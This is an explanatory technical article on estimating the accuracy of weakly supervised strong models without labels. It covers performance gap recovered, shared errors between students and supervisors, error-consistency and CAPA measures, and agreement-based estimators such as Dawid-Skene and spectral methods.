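# Estimating the accuracy of weakly supervised strong models without labels

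## The problem of scoring a student that nobody can grade

Weak-to-strong training means training a capable AI model (the strong student) on answers from a less capable one (the weak supervisor). These answers, some of which are wrong, are called weak labels. The weak supervisor stands in for a human. Developers train language models partly on human demonstrations and ratings, which works as long as people can tell good answers from bad ones. When a task is too hard for people to do this, they become the weak supervisors, and nobody has the correct answers needed to score the student.

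Experiments since 2023 have mostly found that a student trained this way ends up better than its supervisor. Determining this without correct answers to compare against is a separate problem. A label-free estimator is a formula that estimates a model's accuracy from its outputs on unlabeled inputs, though some also need labels from another dataset. Such estimators use agreement between models, the models' confidence or the logical consistency of their answers, and they generally assume something about how errors are distributed. Weak-to-strong training makes such assumptions less plausible, because the student may have learned its supervisor's mistakes.

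### Supervisor, student and ceiling

The standard experiment comes from *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a 2023 OpenAI study by Burns, Izmailov and colleagues. They fine-tuned (further trained) a small pretrained language model on correct labels for a task. This model, the supervisor, then answered a fresh set of examples, and they fine-tuned a much larger model on those answers. For comparison, they also fine-tuned a separate copy of the larger model on correct labels. The accuracy of that copy, called the ceiling, is meant to show the best the large model can do on the task with good teaching.

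The three accuracies combine into one number, the performance gap recovered (PGR):

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor}}$$

PGR is 0 if the student matches its supervisor, 1 if it matches the ceiling, and negative if it does worse than its supervisor. Because PGR divides by the gap between supervisor and ceiling, the same change in student accuracy moves it more when the gap is small. A two-point gain in accuracy raises PGR by 0.1 when the gap is 20 points, and by 0.4 when it is 5.

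Burns and colleagues ran the experiment on 22 language classification datasets, on chess puzzles, and on the data OpenAI used to train ChatGPT's reward models, which predict the response a person would prefer. Students beat their supervisors in almost every case, but the margins varied widely. On the language tasks, the median PGR was about 0.25 with the smallest supervisor and the largest student. Adding a training term that rewarded the student for confidence in its own answers raised it to nearly 0.8. On the reward data, training without this term usually recovered roughly a tenth of the gap.

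Later work kept this measure. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) uses a weak model and a strong model, both trained on correct labels, as the lower and upper reference points for its results. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents search for training methods that maximize PGR. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four published methods on a chat-preference dataset and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents working in parallel reached 0.97 in five days.

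### What the experimenter has and the user lacks

Every term in the PGR formula requires correct labels, and the ceiling model requires them for both training and testing. Experimenters can supply these labels because they use tasks that people can already do and only simulate the difficulty. A user facing a task beyond human ability would have no ceiling model and could not compute PGR.

Burns and colleagues conceded the point in a footnote, where they also said they had checked methods against the true labels many times during development, though they held back their largest model and about half the language tasks. They also measured how much true labels can help. In many of their runs, the student improved early in training and then got worse as it learned the supervisor's errors. On the language tasks, stopping at the step with the best true accuracy gave a PGR 15 percentage points higher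 than training to the end, and 10 points higher than stopping at the step that best fitted the weak labels. They wrote that the first procedure "cheats". A user without true labels can only train to the end or stop at the step that best fits the weak labels. Their list of open problems included whether anyone can reliably estimate a model's error without labels.

Wen and colleagues' agents had feedback that the user lacks. The researchers stripped all labels from the agents' working environment, but the agents could send predictions as often as they liked to a remote service that held the true labels and returned a PGR. The team also relied on labels when it tried one of the better methods in Anthropic's production training, where the gain on held-out evaluation was half a point, within the noise. Without that evaluation, the team would have had no sign that a method with an excellent record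 had stopped working.

Methods that train without an answer key also need one to show that they work. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a procedure that fine-tunes a model on labels the model itself generated, chosen so that each is predictable from the rest. When scored against the correct answers to a set of grade-school math problems and to TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answering, the resulting model matched one trained on correct labels.

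What a user does have is less than this, though it isn't nothing:

- inputs from the real task, without answers, usually in large supply
- the weak labels, and so a record of where each student departs from its supervisor
- as many students as the budget allows, whether from different methods, from different random seeds (the random choices made in training), or from checkpoints saved along the way
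- the probabilities the models attach to their answers, and their answers to related questions that ought to fit together
- perhaps some trusted labels, meaning labels known to be correct, on easier questions

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, study nearly this situation, with unlabeled hard examples, labeled easy ones and a pretrained model. Their results show why relying on the easy labels is tempting and risky. They trained a probe (a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations) on easy statements comparing two numbers, then used it to tell safe computer commands from malicious ones. With Llama 3.1 70B, a mid-2024 model, the probe scored a randomly chosen safe sequence above a randomly chosen malicious one 87% of the time. With the 8B version, it did so only 67% of the time,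 where chance is 50%. A user with labels only for the number comparisons could not have told which of these two results their probe had achieved. Canavan and colleagues warn that such failures can go unnoticed until they do serious damage.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes two ways forward for training on easier tasks. Researchers could learn enough about how models generalize to predict performance on the hard task from performance on the easy one, or they could get better at evaluating the hard task directly. Label-free estimation attempts the second, but it also implicitly assumes a good deal about how models generalize.

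### Level and rank

Someone deciding whether to rely on a student model's answers needs to know its accuracy, say 80%, while someone choosing among five training methods only needs to know how they rank. An estimator can get the accuracies roughly right and the ranking wrong, or the reverse.

Suppose three models have true accuracies of 74%, 75% and 76%. One estimator puts them at 90%, 93% and 96%, which is at least 16 points too high for each model but ranks them correctly. A second estimator puts them at 76%, 75% and 74%, which is within two points for each model but reverses the order. Rank fidelity is how closely an estimator's order matches the true one. It is often measured with Spearman's rank correlation, which runs from 1 for the same order to −1 for the opposite order, so the first estimator scores 1 and the second −1. Selection regret is the accuracy lost by choosing the model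 with the highest estimate instead of the best model. The second estimator's regret is only two points because the models' true accuracies are so close.

For a fixed task, supervisor and ceiling, PGR increases linearly with the student's accuracy. Ranking students by accuracy therefore also ranks them by PGR, even when the supervisor's accuracy and the ceiling are unknown. The two rankings may differ when students are compared across tasks.

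Real measurements show this split. *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (Deng, Tu and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve label-free scores on image classifiers in two tasks. The first held one classifier fixed and measured how well each score tracked its accuracy across many test sets. The second held the test set fixed and used each score to rank many classifiers. One score, average energy, is computed from a model's raw outputs before they become probabilities. In the first task, a straight line from energy to accuracy explained about 80% of the variation, on average. In the second, energy's mean rank correlation was 0.42, and on one re-collected set of photographs it was −0.23, so choosing a classifier by energy there would have been worse than choosing at random. Another score, which rewards predictions that are confident and also spread over many classes, explained 96% of the variation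 in the first task but had a mean rank correlation of 0.68 in the second, with −0.19 on a set of wildlife photographs. These are different statistics, so the size of the drop between them has no exact meaning. Fitting the line also requires labeled test sets, so a close fit doesn't by itself provide a label-free estimate of accuracy. Still, the best score in the study did well at both tasks (98% and 0.88), so the failures are specific to particular scores, and a user can't assume that a score that works for one task will work for the other.

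Students are harder to rank when their accuracies are close. Rammouz, Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Reliably Rank Model Performance across Domains without Labeled Data?*, planted errors in a classifier's predictions so that its accuracy differed more and more between product categories, and the estimated ranking improved as the differences grew. They ranked categories for one classifier rather than rival students, but in either case an estimator's noise should matter less when the accuracies are further apart. Some methods produce a ranking without estimating accuracy at all. Dhurandhar, Nair and colleagues (2024), in *Ranking Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, had language models judge one another in groups of three to identify the worst, and built a full ranking from those judgments.

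Can unlimited unlabeled data settle the order, given a clever enough method? In general it can't, and Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, have a small counterexample that can be checked by hand. The answers here are numbers, and a model's score is its mean squared error. Let $u$, $z$ and $v$ be independent coin flips worth $+1$ or $-1$. Two supervisors answer

$$g_1 = 2u + z + v, \qquad g_2 = -2u + z - v.$$

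The student can represent $u$ and $z$ but not $v$, so training on each supervisor gives the students $s_1 = 2u + z$ and $s_2 = -2u + z$. Suppose the true answer $f$ is either $\tfrac12 u + v$ or its negative. The inputs, the weak labels and both students are identical in the two cases. In the first case, $s_1$ has an error of 4.25 and $s_2$ has an error of 8.25. In the second, the errors are swapped. Any rule that picks a student using only this information therefore picks the worse one in one of the two cases.

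The reason is plain from the difference between the two errors,

$$\mathbb{E}[(s_1-f)^2] - \mathbb{E}[(s_2-f)^2] = \mathbb{E}[s_1^2] - \mathbb{E}[s_2^2] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[f\,(s_1 - s_2)],$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over inputs. The user can compute the first two terms on the right. The third contains the truth. A student's gain over its own supervisor has the same form, with the supervisor in place of one student, but it depends on a different piece of the truth, so knowing the gains need not reveal the order. In the example the two even pull apart: in each world the student that improves on its supervisor (by 3) is the worse student, and the better one has an error 1 higher than its supervisor's.

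Li and Cai prove their results for squared error and for students that are linear in their training labels, and all their experiments use synthetic data, so the theorems don't transfer directly to a fine-tuned language model. They also show that little information is missing in this setting, because the number of trusted labels needed to choose well grows at most with the number of supervisors and doesn't depend on the size of the student's representation. For a user with no trusted labels, the example means that every ranking rests on an assumption about the truth.

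### Familiar data, unfamiliar data and calibration

Many of those assumptions concern how the test questions relate to the training questions. In-distribution (ID) data resemble the data a model trained on, and out-of-distribution (OOD) data differ from them systematically. Wen and colleagues tested on both. For code checking, the ID questions were easy to medium programming problems, and the OOD questions were medium-hard to very hard. For chat preferences, the OOD questions came from different benchmarks.

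Weak-to-strong training does not fit this vocabulary well. A user who has trusted labels for easy questions and wants to estimate accuracy on hard ones faces an ordinary OOD problem. But a student may have trained on the hard questions themselves, with weak labels. The test inputs are then familiar and the problem is in the labels, so an estimator that only detects unusual inputs would miss it.

Calibration is the other recurring assumption. A model is calibrated if answers it gives with confidence $p$ are right a fraction $p$ of the time, so that about 90 of 100 answers given with 90% confidence are correct. A calibrated model's average confidence equals its accuracy, which would solve the level problem. But a model can be calibrated without being skilled. For example, a model that gives 50% to every item in an evenly balanced set of yes-or-no questions is calibrated but useless. Many methods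 for calibrating a model on ID data also fail to keep it calibrated when the data shift, as Deng and colleagues note.

### Students A and B

One example with invented numbers is enough to compare the estimators. Out of 100 yes-or-no questions, the supervisor answers 70 correctly and the ceiling model answers 90 correctly. Two students train on the supervisor's answers, A with early stopping and B for longer.

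| Illustration, out of 100 questions | Student A | Student B |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor errors copied | 17 | 27 |
| Supervisor errors corrected | 13 | 3 |
| New errors added | 3 | 1 |
| Right answers | 80 | 72 |
| PGR | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Answers that match the weak labels | 84 | 96 |
| Answers on which two seeds agree | 95 | 98 |

A keeps 67 of the supervisor's 70 right answers and corrects 13 of its 30 mistakes, so it gets 80 questions right. Each question has only two possible answers, so A also matches the weak labels on the 17 questions that both get wrong, for a total of 67 + 17 = 84 matches. B gets 69 + 3 = 72 questions right and matches the weak labels on 69 + 27 = 96. The PGR is 10/20 for A and 2/20 for B.

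The pattern is invented but plausible. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025), a theoretical study of small networks, reports experiments in which students beat their supervisor early in training and then often fell to its accuracy or below. Burns and colleagues found that students trained in the plain way agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, as both A and B do here.

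A user sees only the last two rows of the table, and B looks better on both. As an estimate of accuracy, the match with the weak labels is four points too high for A and 24 too high for B. Ranking the students by this match puts the worse one first, a selection regret of 8 points. Simply preferring the student that disagrees more with the weak labels does not solve the problem. A disagrees with them on 16 questions, and if the weak labels had been right on all 16, A's match would still be 84 but its accuracy would be 54.

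## Why students and supervisors make the same mistakes

In the illustration, student A repeated 17 of its supervisor's 30 mistakes and student B repeated 27. How often students repeat their supervisors' mistakes in practice matters for every label-free estimator that compares models, because without an answer key, agreement on a wrong answer looks the same as agreement on a right one.

Students and supervisors make the same mistakes for two main reasons. A student trained on its supervisor's answers may learn to reproduce the mistakes in them. Developers also pretrain most language models on much the same text, so the two models may make some of the same mistakes even before the student is trained on weak labels. A user can avoid copied errors by comparing the supervisor with a model that wasn't trained on its labels, but any shared errors from pretraining would remain.

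### Copied errors

A student can carry a mistake over to new questions only if something in the questions predicts it. Burns and colleagues tested this with artificial weak labels. They started from correct answers and flipped enough of them to match a real supervisor's error rate, but varied which ones they flipped. In one set they flipped answers at random, and in others they flipped the answers to the longest or the shortest questions. They also used the ceiling model to choose, flipping either the answers it was least confident about or the ones it got right most confidently. The PGR of the resulting students varied enormously, even though the label sets were equally accurate. Students often kept improving throughout training when the flips were random. When the flips followed question length, students fitted the errors much faster than they fitted a real supervisor's.

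A simpler experiment in the same study shows why. The team trained linear classifiers on a model's internal representation of science questions. The supervisors could use only some of the features. The student could use all of them, so it could reproduce any supervisor exactly, and it barely improved on them. When the team instead trained the student on correct labels, with enough flipped at random to match the supervisors' accuracy, it became much more accurate than its labels. The team then added random noise to the labels of a supervisor that used 300 features. The student ended up about as accurate as that supervisor had been before the noise, because training removed the noise but kept the supervisor's own mistakes.

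Li and Cai have a similar result for squared error, where a student inherits only the parts of an error that it can represent. In one of their examples, the supervisors' average squared error is 5 in two cases that differ only in whether the student can represent the largest part of that error. The student's error is 3 in one case and 6 in the other.

Burns and colleagues also made copying trivial by adding to every question a sentence that gave the weak label as someone's opinion. Average PGR fell from about 0.2 on the original tasks to 0.002, and from about 0.8 to 0.046 with the extra training term for confidence. This case is extreme, but they had reason to worry about it because a model trained on a great deal of human writing may be very good at predicting people's answers, including their mistakes. Their students had no special practice at predicting small language models, so their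 experiments may understate how much a future student would copy from human supervisors.

Real supervisors' errors fall somewhere between random noise and a rule as simple as question length, and students often improve for a while before they start to fit those errors. On the ChatGPT reward data, this happened when the student was much larger than its supervisor. Accuracy started to drop well before the student finished its first pass through the training data, so the drop can't have come from memorizing repeated examples. *From Linear to Nonlinear* proves a version of this for small networks. With enough data, there is with high probability a stopping time at which the student answers every training example correctly, including those the supervisor mislabeled.

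Random label noise doesn't seem to make large networks worse late in training. *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?* (2026) reports that large, deep image classifiers reached their best test accuracy after completely fitting their training labels, even when those labels were very noisy. So if a large student gets worse late in training, it has probably learned something systematic from the weak labels.

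Burns and colleagues found that larger students repeated fewer of the supervisor's errors than smaller ones did, despite having more capacity to fit those errors. Theorists have attributed such results to greater capacity, regularization (penalties that keep a model simple) or early stopping. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) shows that none of these is strictly necessary. In its linear regression setting, the student is the same kind of model as the supervisor and trains to convergence. The number of weak labels is enough to explain the student's advantage there. Burns and colleagues also note that plain training on unlimited weak labels should produce a perfect copy of the supervisor.

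More recent measurements come from distillation, in which a student learns from a teacher that is usually the more capable of the two. *ErrOPD* (2026) planted an error in several teachers by training them to cut lists short after the seventh item. One teacher made the error in 48% of its samples and another in 78%. After 42 training steps, their students trained with forward KL made it in 25% and 63% of samples, respectively. Forward KL penalizes a student for giving low probability to outputs that are likely under the teacher. Students trained with reverse KL, which penalizes outputs that are unlikely under the teacher, hardly ever made the error. Most outputs from the students in the 63% case were too malformed to parse, so that figure deserves some caution. Still, the same teacher can evidently pass on many of its errors or almost none, depending on the training objective.

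*Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026) measured copying in the opposite direction, by having a teacher continue solutions a student had begun. As the student's part got longer, the share of correct continuations fell from 82% to 29%, and the share that ended in the student's wrong answer rose from 1% to 35%. The teacher rarely gave that answer when it started from scratch, so it must usually have copied the answer from the student. Most data on shared errors lack this comparison, which separates copying from a common background. The teacher could still recognize mistakes, and 73% to 81% of the errors it flagged when asked to list those in the student's text were real, even on solutions it could seldom complete correctly.

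### Measuring shared errors

The agreement rate is a poor measure of shared error because accurate models agree mostly on questions they both answer correctly. The table shows how two pairs of models answered 100 yes-or-no questions.

| Illustration, out of 100 questions | Pair 1 | Pair 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers, each model | 90 | 70 |
| Both right | 81 | 61 |
| Both wrong | 1 | 21 |
| Same answer | 82 | 82 |
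| Same answer expected from independent errors | 82 | 58 |
| Error consistency | 0 | 0.57 |

Both pairs agree on 82 questions. The first pair's errors are independent, but each model in the second pair shares 21 of its 30 mistakes with the other.

The last row corrects for accuracy. Error consistency, which Geirhos and colleagues introduced in 2020 to compare image classifiers with people, is

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}, \qquad c_{\text{exp}} = a_1 a_2 + (1-a_1)(1-a_2).$$

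Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of questions on which the models are both right or both wrong, and $a_1$ and $a_2$ are their accuracies. Students A and B have error consistencies of 0.58 and 0.90 with their supervisor. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) points out that $\kappa$ is a rescaled covariance, here between one model being right and the other being right. It is therefore positive whenever some questions are harder for both models, even if neither has influenced the other.

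*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) shows that unequal accuracies also limit how high $\kappa$ can go. If a supervisor is 70% accurate and a student 90%, they can share at most 10 errors per 100 examples, so $\kappa$ can't exceed 0.41. If either model is perfect, $\kappa$ is 0 however bad the other one is. A low $\kappa$ may mean only that one model is much more accurate than the other.

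With more than two options, error consistency has another flaw, because it treats two models that give different wrong answers as consistent. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, corrected this with a measure they call chance adjusted probabilistic agreement (CAPA). Its observed agreement is the chance that the two models would pick the same option if each sampled from its own probabilities:

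$$c^p_{\text{obs}} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\;\sum_{i} p_1(o_i)\,p_2(o_i),$$

where $D$ is the set of questions and $p_1(o_i)$ is the probability that the first model gives to option $o_i$. The expected agreement uses $\bar p_1$ and $\bar p_2$, the average probability each model puts on the correct option:

$$c^p_{\text{exp}} = \bar p_1 \bar p_2 + (1-\bar p_1)(1-\bar p_2)\,\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\frac{1}{|O(x)|-1},$$

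where $|O(x)|$ is the number of options. The second term assumes that each model spreads its remaining probability evenly over the wrong options. CAPA then combines the two quantities in the same way as error consistency. It is 0 for independent models and positive when they agree more than their accuracies would produce.

A cruder alternative is to count how often the two models give the same answer when both are wrong. This is easy to interpret but useless for yes-or-no questions, because two wrong models always agree. For numerical answers, researchers usually correlate the two models' errors.

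| Measure | What it needs labels for |
|---|---|
| Agreement rate | Nothing |
| Error consistency | Marking answers right or wrong; on yes-or-no questions, only the two accuracies |
| CAPA | The average probability on the correct option |
| Agreement when both are wrong | Finding the questions that both get wrong |
| Correlation of numerical errors | The true value for each question |

On yes-or-no questions, $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the agreement rate, so a user could compute error consistency from unlabeled data and the two accuracies. But the student's accuracy is what the user is trying to estimate. Li and Cai describe the general obstacle, which is that adding any function to the truth and subtracting it from every model's error leaves all the models' outputs unchanged. Disagreements between models therefore show how their errors differ, but not any error they all share.

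### Errors from common pretraining

With labeled benchmarks, researchers can measure shared errors in models that weren't deliberately trained on one another's answers. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) did this with two public leaderboards in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On Helm, which had 71 models and about 14,000 four-option questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. On a HuggingFace leaderboard with 349 models and mostly ten-option questions, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance, and every pair of models gave the same wrong answer more often than chance.

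They then used regression to find which pairs of models agreed most on wrong answers. On HuggingFace, sharing a developer added 6.6 percentage points to agreement, and sharing a base architecture added 7.6. On Helm, sharing a developer added only 2.2 points. A one-standard-deviation increase in either model's accuracy added about 5.5 points there, and agreement rose further when both models were accurate. Choosing a supervisor from another company would therefore help a little, but two good models from different companies may still share many errors.

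Goel and colleagues found the same link between similarity and accuracy using CAPA. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. Similarity rose with accuracy on both benchmarks. It was only slightly higher on harder questions, so difficulty doesn't explain much of the trend. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, so later training might contribute to it as well as pretraining, though they describe this part of their analysis as preliminary.

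Kim and colleagues also tried using one model as a judge, treating its answers as correct when grading the others. This overstated the accuracy of models less accurate than the judge, especially those from the same developer, and understated the accuracy of better models. Grading a student against its supervisor's answers has a similar problem. On yes-or-no questions, the student's score exceeds its true accuracy by the share of questions on which it repeats the supervisor's mistake, minus the share on which it corrects one. This difference can be negative, and Burns and colleagues mention that agreement fell below the student's true accuracy in a handful of cases, where their confidence term worked best.

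Models' errors are also highly correlated in forecasting, although these correlations are harder to interpret. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all since replaced, for probabilities on 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77. Some of the questions had resolved as early as 2019, so the models might have seen the outcomes in training. Spiro flagged a question as probably leaked if all three models were correct and gave a probability above 95% or below 5%. Without the flagged questions, which made up 27% of the set, the correlation was 0.78 across the remaining 414. The rule misses leaks that reached only one or two models, but leakage doesn't look like the main explanation for the correlation.

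A bigger problem with the 0.77 correlation is that the same outcome enters every model's error, because an error here is the forecast minus the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. Two models that answered 50% to everything would have perfectly correlated errors despite having no misconception in common. Some of the 0.77 must come from this. A better test would compare forecasts separately for events that happened and events that didn't. This would test conditional independence, the assumption that once the true answer is known, one model's mistake doesn't help predict another's. Spiro cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, but these are comparable to the 0.77 only if they come from the same calculation on similar questions.

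*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models in Fermi Estimation* (2026) deals with a version of this problem in Fermi questions, which ask for rough estimates of quantities. Models could share errors on these questions just by guessing too low on huge quantities. The errors of 15 small models correlated at 0.83 on average, or at 0.60 to 0.69 after the study removed the trend with the size of the quantity and limited the influence of extreme items. Combining all 15 models didn't reduce the average bias at all, whereas independent errors would have made it almost four times smaller. Models from the same family were not detectably more alike than others, unlike in Kim and colleagues' data.

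Shared pretraining isn't the only possible cause of these patterns. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, which the study often attributes to an attractive wrong option. To account for this, *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compares the observed agreement with the agreement that each question's wrong options would produce anyway. CAPA makes no such adjustment. Errors in the answer key are another possible cause. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) describes a question whose official answer is B, but all four models tested chose D. The Fermi study checked for such errors, and removing the 5.5% of questions with suspect answers changed little.

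For estimating accuracy, the cause of shared mistakes matters less than their effect. At least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of the Colombian legal questions, but their majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. If the errors of 15 models this accurate had been independent, the majority vote would almost always have been right.

### Where student and supervisor differ

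Students and supervisors share only some of their errors, so students can still gain from supervision. Goel and colleagues trained students on 15 of the tasks that Burns and colleagues had used, with 12 pairings of a weak model and a strong one. The strong models averaged 75.1% before training. The supervisors, which had already trained on the tasks, scored 4.1 points higher than that. After training, the students were 7.4 points above the strong models' starting average, and the ceiling models were 11.2 points above it.

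They then split the test questions by whether the supervisor and the ceiling model were right. Where the supervisor was wrong and the ceiling model was right, students were right 71.9% of the time. These are yes-or-no tasks, so the students repeated the supervisor's answer on the other 28%. The strong model could answer these questions correctly, so copying is a more likely explanation than a shared gap in knowledge.

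On questions that the supervisor got right and the ceiling model got wrong, students were right 42.2% of the time. Goel and colleagues conclude that the supervisor must have taught them something the strong model didn't know. That is plausible but a little too strong, because two training runs of the same model differ on some questions by chance. Training a second ceiling model with another random seed would show how much of the 42.2% comes from this variation. If supervisors do know things the strong model doesn't, the usual ceiling is too low. A model that was right whenever the supervisor or the ceiling model was right would have gained 14.1 points, and its PGR would be above 1.

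Students also gained more on tasks where they had resembled their supervisor less before training. The correlation between the gain and CAPA, the similarity measure that Goel and colleagues used, was −0.85, but it fell to −0.35 after controlling for the accuracy gap between the two models. The −0.35 figure is safer to rely on because a large accuracy gap both limits how similar two models can be and gives the student more to learn. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) derives a relationship in the same direction for a simplified model. A user could measure raw agreement between supervisor and student before training, but would need correct labels to convert it to CAPA.

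## Solving for accuracy from agreement between classifiers

The agreement rate between two models isn't enough to determine their accuracies. Two models that agree on 62% of yes-or-no questions might be 70% and 80% accurate, or 62% and 100%, or many other combinations. A third model adds one more unknown accuracy but two more agreement rates, which makes three equations for three unknowns. If the models' mistakes are independent, these equations have an exact solution.

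### Three models and three agreement rates

Write each answer as $+1$ for yes and $-1$ for no. Let $y$ be the true answer and $f_i$ the answer of model $i$. The product $f_i y$ is then $+1$ if the model is right and $-1$ if it is wrong, and its average is

$$b_i = \mathbb{E}[f_i y] = 2a_i - 1,$$

where $a_i$ is the model's accuracy. A model at chance has $b = 0$ and a perfect model has $b = 1$. In the same way, the product of two models' answers is $+1$ when they agree and $-1$ when they differ, so

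$$m_{ij} = \mathbb{E}[f_i f_j] = 2c_{ij} - 1,$$

where $c_{ij}$ is their agreement rate. A user can compute every $m$ from unlabeled questions, but none of the $b$'s.

Since $y^2 = 1$, the product $f_i f_j$ equals $(f_i y)(f_j y)$. If one model being right says nothing about whether another is right, the average of this product equals the product of the averages, and $m_{ij} = b_i b_j$. With three models,

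$$\frac{m_{12}\,m_{13}}{m_{23}} = \frac{(b_1 b_2)(b_1 b_3)}{b_2 b_3} = b_1^2, \qquad\text{so}\qquad b_1 = \pm\sqrt{\frac{m_{12}\,m_{13}}{m_{23}}}.$$

Swapping the indices gives the other two. The agreement rates would be the same if all three models reversed every answer, so they don't determine the sign. The user therefore has to assume that the models do better than chance.

For example, three models that are 70%, 80% and 80% accurate have $b$'s of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.6. If their mistakes are independent, the $m$'s are 0.24, 0.24 and 0.36, which correspond to agreement rates of 62%, 62% and 68%. Someone who knows only these rates can calculate $b_1 = \sqrt{0.24 \times 0.24 / 0.36} = 0.4$, which means the first model is 70% accurate, and can recover the 80% accuracy of the other two in the same way.

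The formula becomes unstable when the models' accuracy is close to chance, because it then divides by a small number. Three independent models with 55% accuracy agree on 50.5% of questions, so each $m$ is only 0.01. An error of half a percentage point in one agreement rate would double that $m$ or reduce it to zero.

### The supervisor and two seeds of one student

In weak-to-strong training, the easiest three models to get are the supervisor and two students trained on its labels with different seeds. The table shows the formula applied to students A and B, using their agreement rates from the earlier illustration.

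| Illustration | Agreement rates | Estimated accuracies | True accuracies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three independent models | 62%, 62%, 68% | 70%, 80%, 80% | 70%, 80%, 80% |
| Supervisor and two seeds of A | 84%, 84%, 95% | 86%, 97%, 97% | 70%, 80%, 80% |
| Supervisor and two seeds of B | 96%, 96%, 98% | 97%, 99%, 99% | 70%, 72%, 72% |

The estimates are 17 points too high for A and 27 points too high for B, and they put the worse student first.

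When mistakes aren't independent, the equation for agreement has another term:

$$m_{ij} = b_i b_j + 4\,(e_{ij} - e_i e_j),$$

where $e_i$ is the share of questions that model $i$ gets wrong and $e_{ij}$ is the share that both get wrong. Student A and its supervisor share 17 mistakes, while independence would give them 6. The extra term is therefore 0.44, which is larger than the 0.24 that comes from their accuracies. For two seeds of A it is 0.54, compared with 0.36. The formula treats all of this agreement as evidence of accuracy.

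The supervisor doesn't affect the students' estimated accuracies here. Both students agree with it equally often, so its two agreement rates cancel, leaving $b = \sqrt{m_{23}}$, which depends only on how often the students agree with each other. If we replaced the supervisor with an equally accurate model whose mistakes were independent of the students', the estimate for that model would be lower, at 63%, but the estimate for student A would still be 97%.

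A user might notice the problem because the same supervisor's estimated accuracy is 86% when solved with A and 97% when solved with B. Solving for the supervisor, A and B together can make the problem more obvious. If all of B's corrections and new errors are also among A's, the two students agree on 88 questions, and B's estimated accuracy comes out just above 100%.

But consistent estimates aren't evidence of independence. Suppose that three students each disagree with the supervisor on an independently chosen random 10% of questions. If the supervisor is 70% accurate, each student is 66% accurate. Every pair of students agrees on 82% of questions, and each student matches the supervisor on 90%. Whichever three of the four models the user picks, the formula gives 90% for a student and 100% for the supervisor. These estimates are consistent, but they measure how well each model reproduces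 the supervisor's answers.

### Estimators for more than three models

In 1979, Dawid and Skene proposed a way to estimate the error rates of several observers who classify the same cases, without knowing the true answers. The procedure usually starts with the majority vote as a guess at the true answers. It then scores each observer against this guess, separately for cases where the answer is yes (the observer's sensitivity) and cases where it is no (the specificity). A new vote gives more weight to observers with better scores, and the two steps repeat until the answers stop changing.

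Each round makes the observed answers at least as probable as before under the assumed model, in which classifiers err independently given the truth. But Parisi, Strino and colleagues (2013) point out in *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data* that the procedure often stops at a local optimum, so the result depends on the first guess. When most of the classifiers are students of one supervisor, the first guess will be close to the weak labels.

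Parisi and colleagues' own method needs no first guess. It also handles models that favor one answer, as they often do, while the square-root formula can misjudge their accuracy. Suppose three models are each right on 90% of the questions whose answer is yes and 50% of those whose answer is no, with equal numbers of both. Their mistakes are conditionally independent, meaning independent within each group. Their accuracy is 70%, but they agree on 66% of questions, so the formula gives 78%. They agree more often than the formula assumes for models with 70% accuracy because they all do better on the questions whose answer is yes.

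Subtracting the agreement that comes from the models' overall preference for yes or no solves this. What remains is the covariance of their answers:

$$q_{ij} = \mathbb{E}[f_i f_j] - \mathbb{E}[f_i]\,\mathbb{E}[f_j] = (1-d^2)(2\pi_i - 1)(2\pi_j - 1).$$

Here $\pi_i$ is the balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, and $d$ is the share of questions whose answer is yes minus the share whose answer is no. In the example, the covariance is $0.32 - 0.16 = 0.16$, which gives the correct 70%. Each covariance between two different models is a product of one number per model, so a table of these covariances has rank one, and its leading eigenvector gives those numbers up to a common factor. Sorting them ranks the models by balanced accuracy but doesn't give the accuracies themselves, because $d$ is unknown.

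Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger (2014), in *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data*, found the level by also looking at models three at a time. The average product of three models' deviations from their mean answers is

$$T_{ijk} = -2d\,(1-d^2)(2\pi_i-1)(2\pi_j-1)(2\pi_k-1).$$

Comparing its size with the covariances gives $d$, and then the sensitivity and specificity of each model. This requires any three models to be conditionally independent and most models to do better than chance. The estimation errors shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ questions, and simulations with ten independent classifiers followed this pattern.

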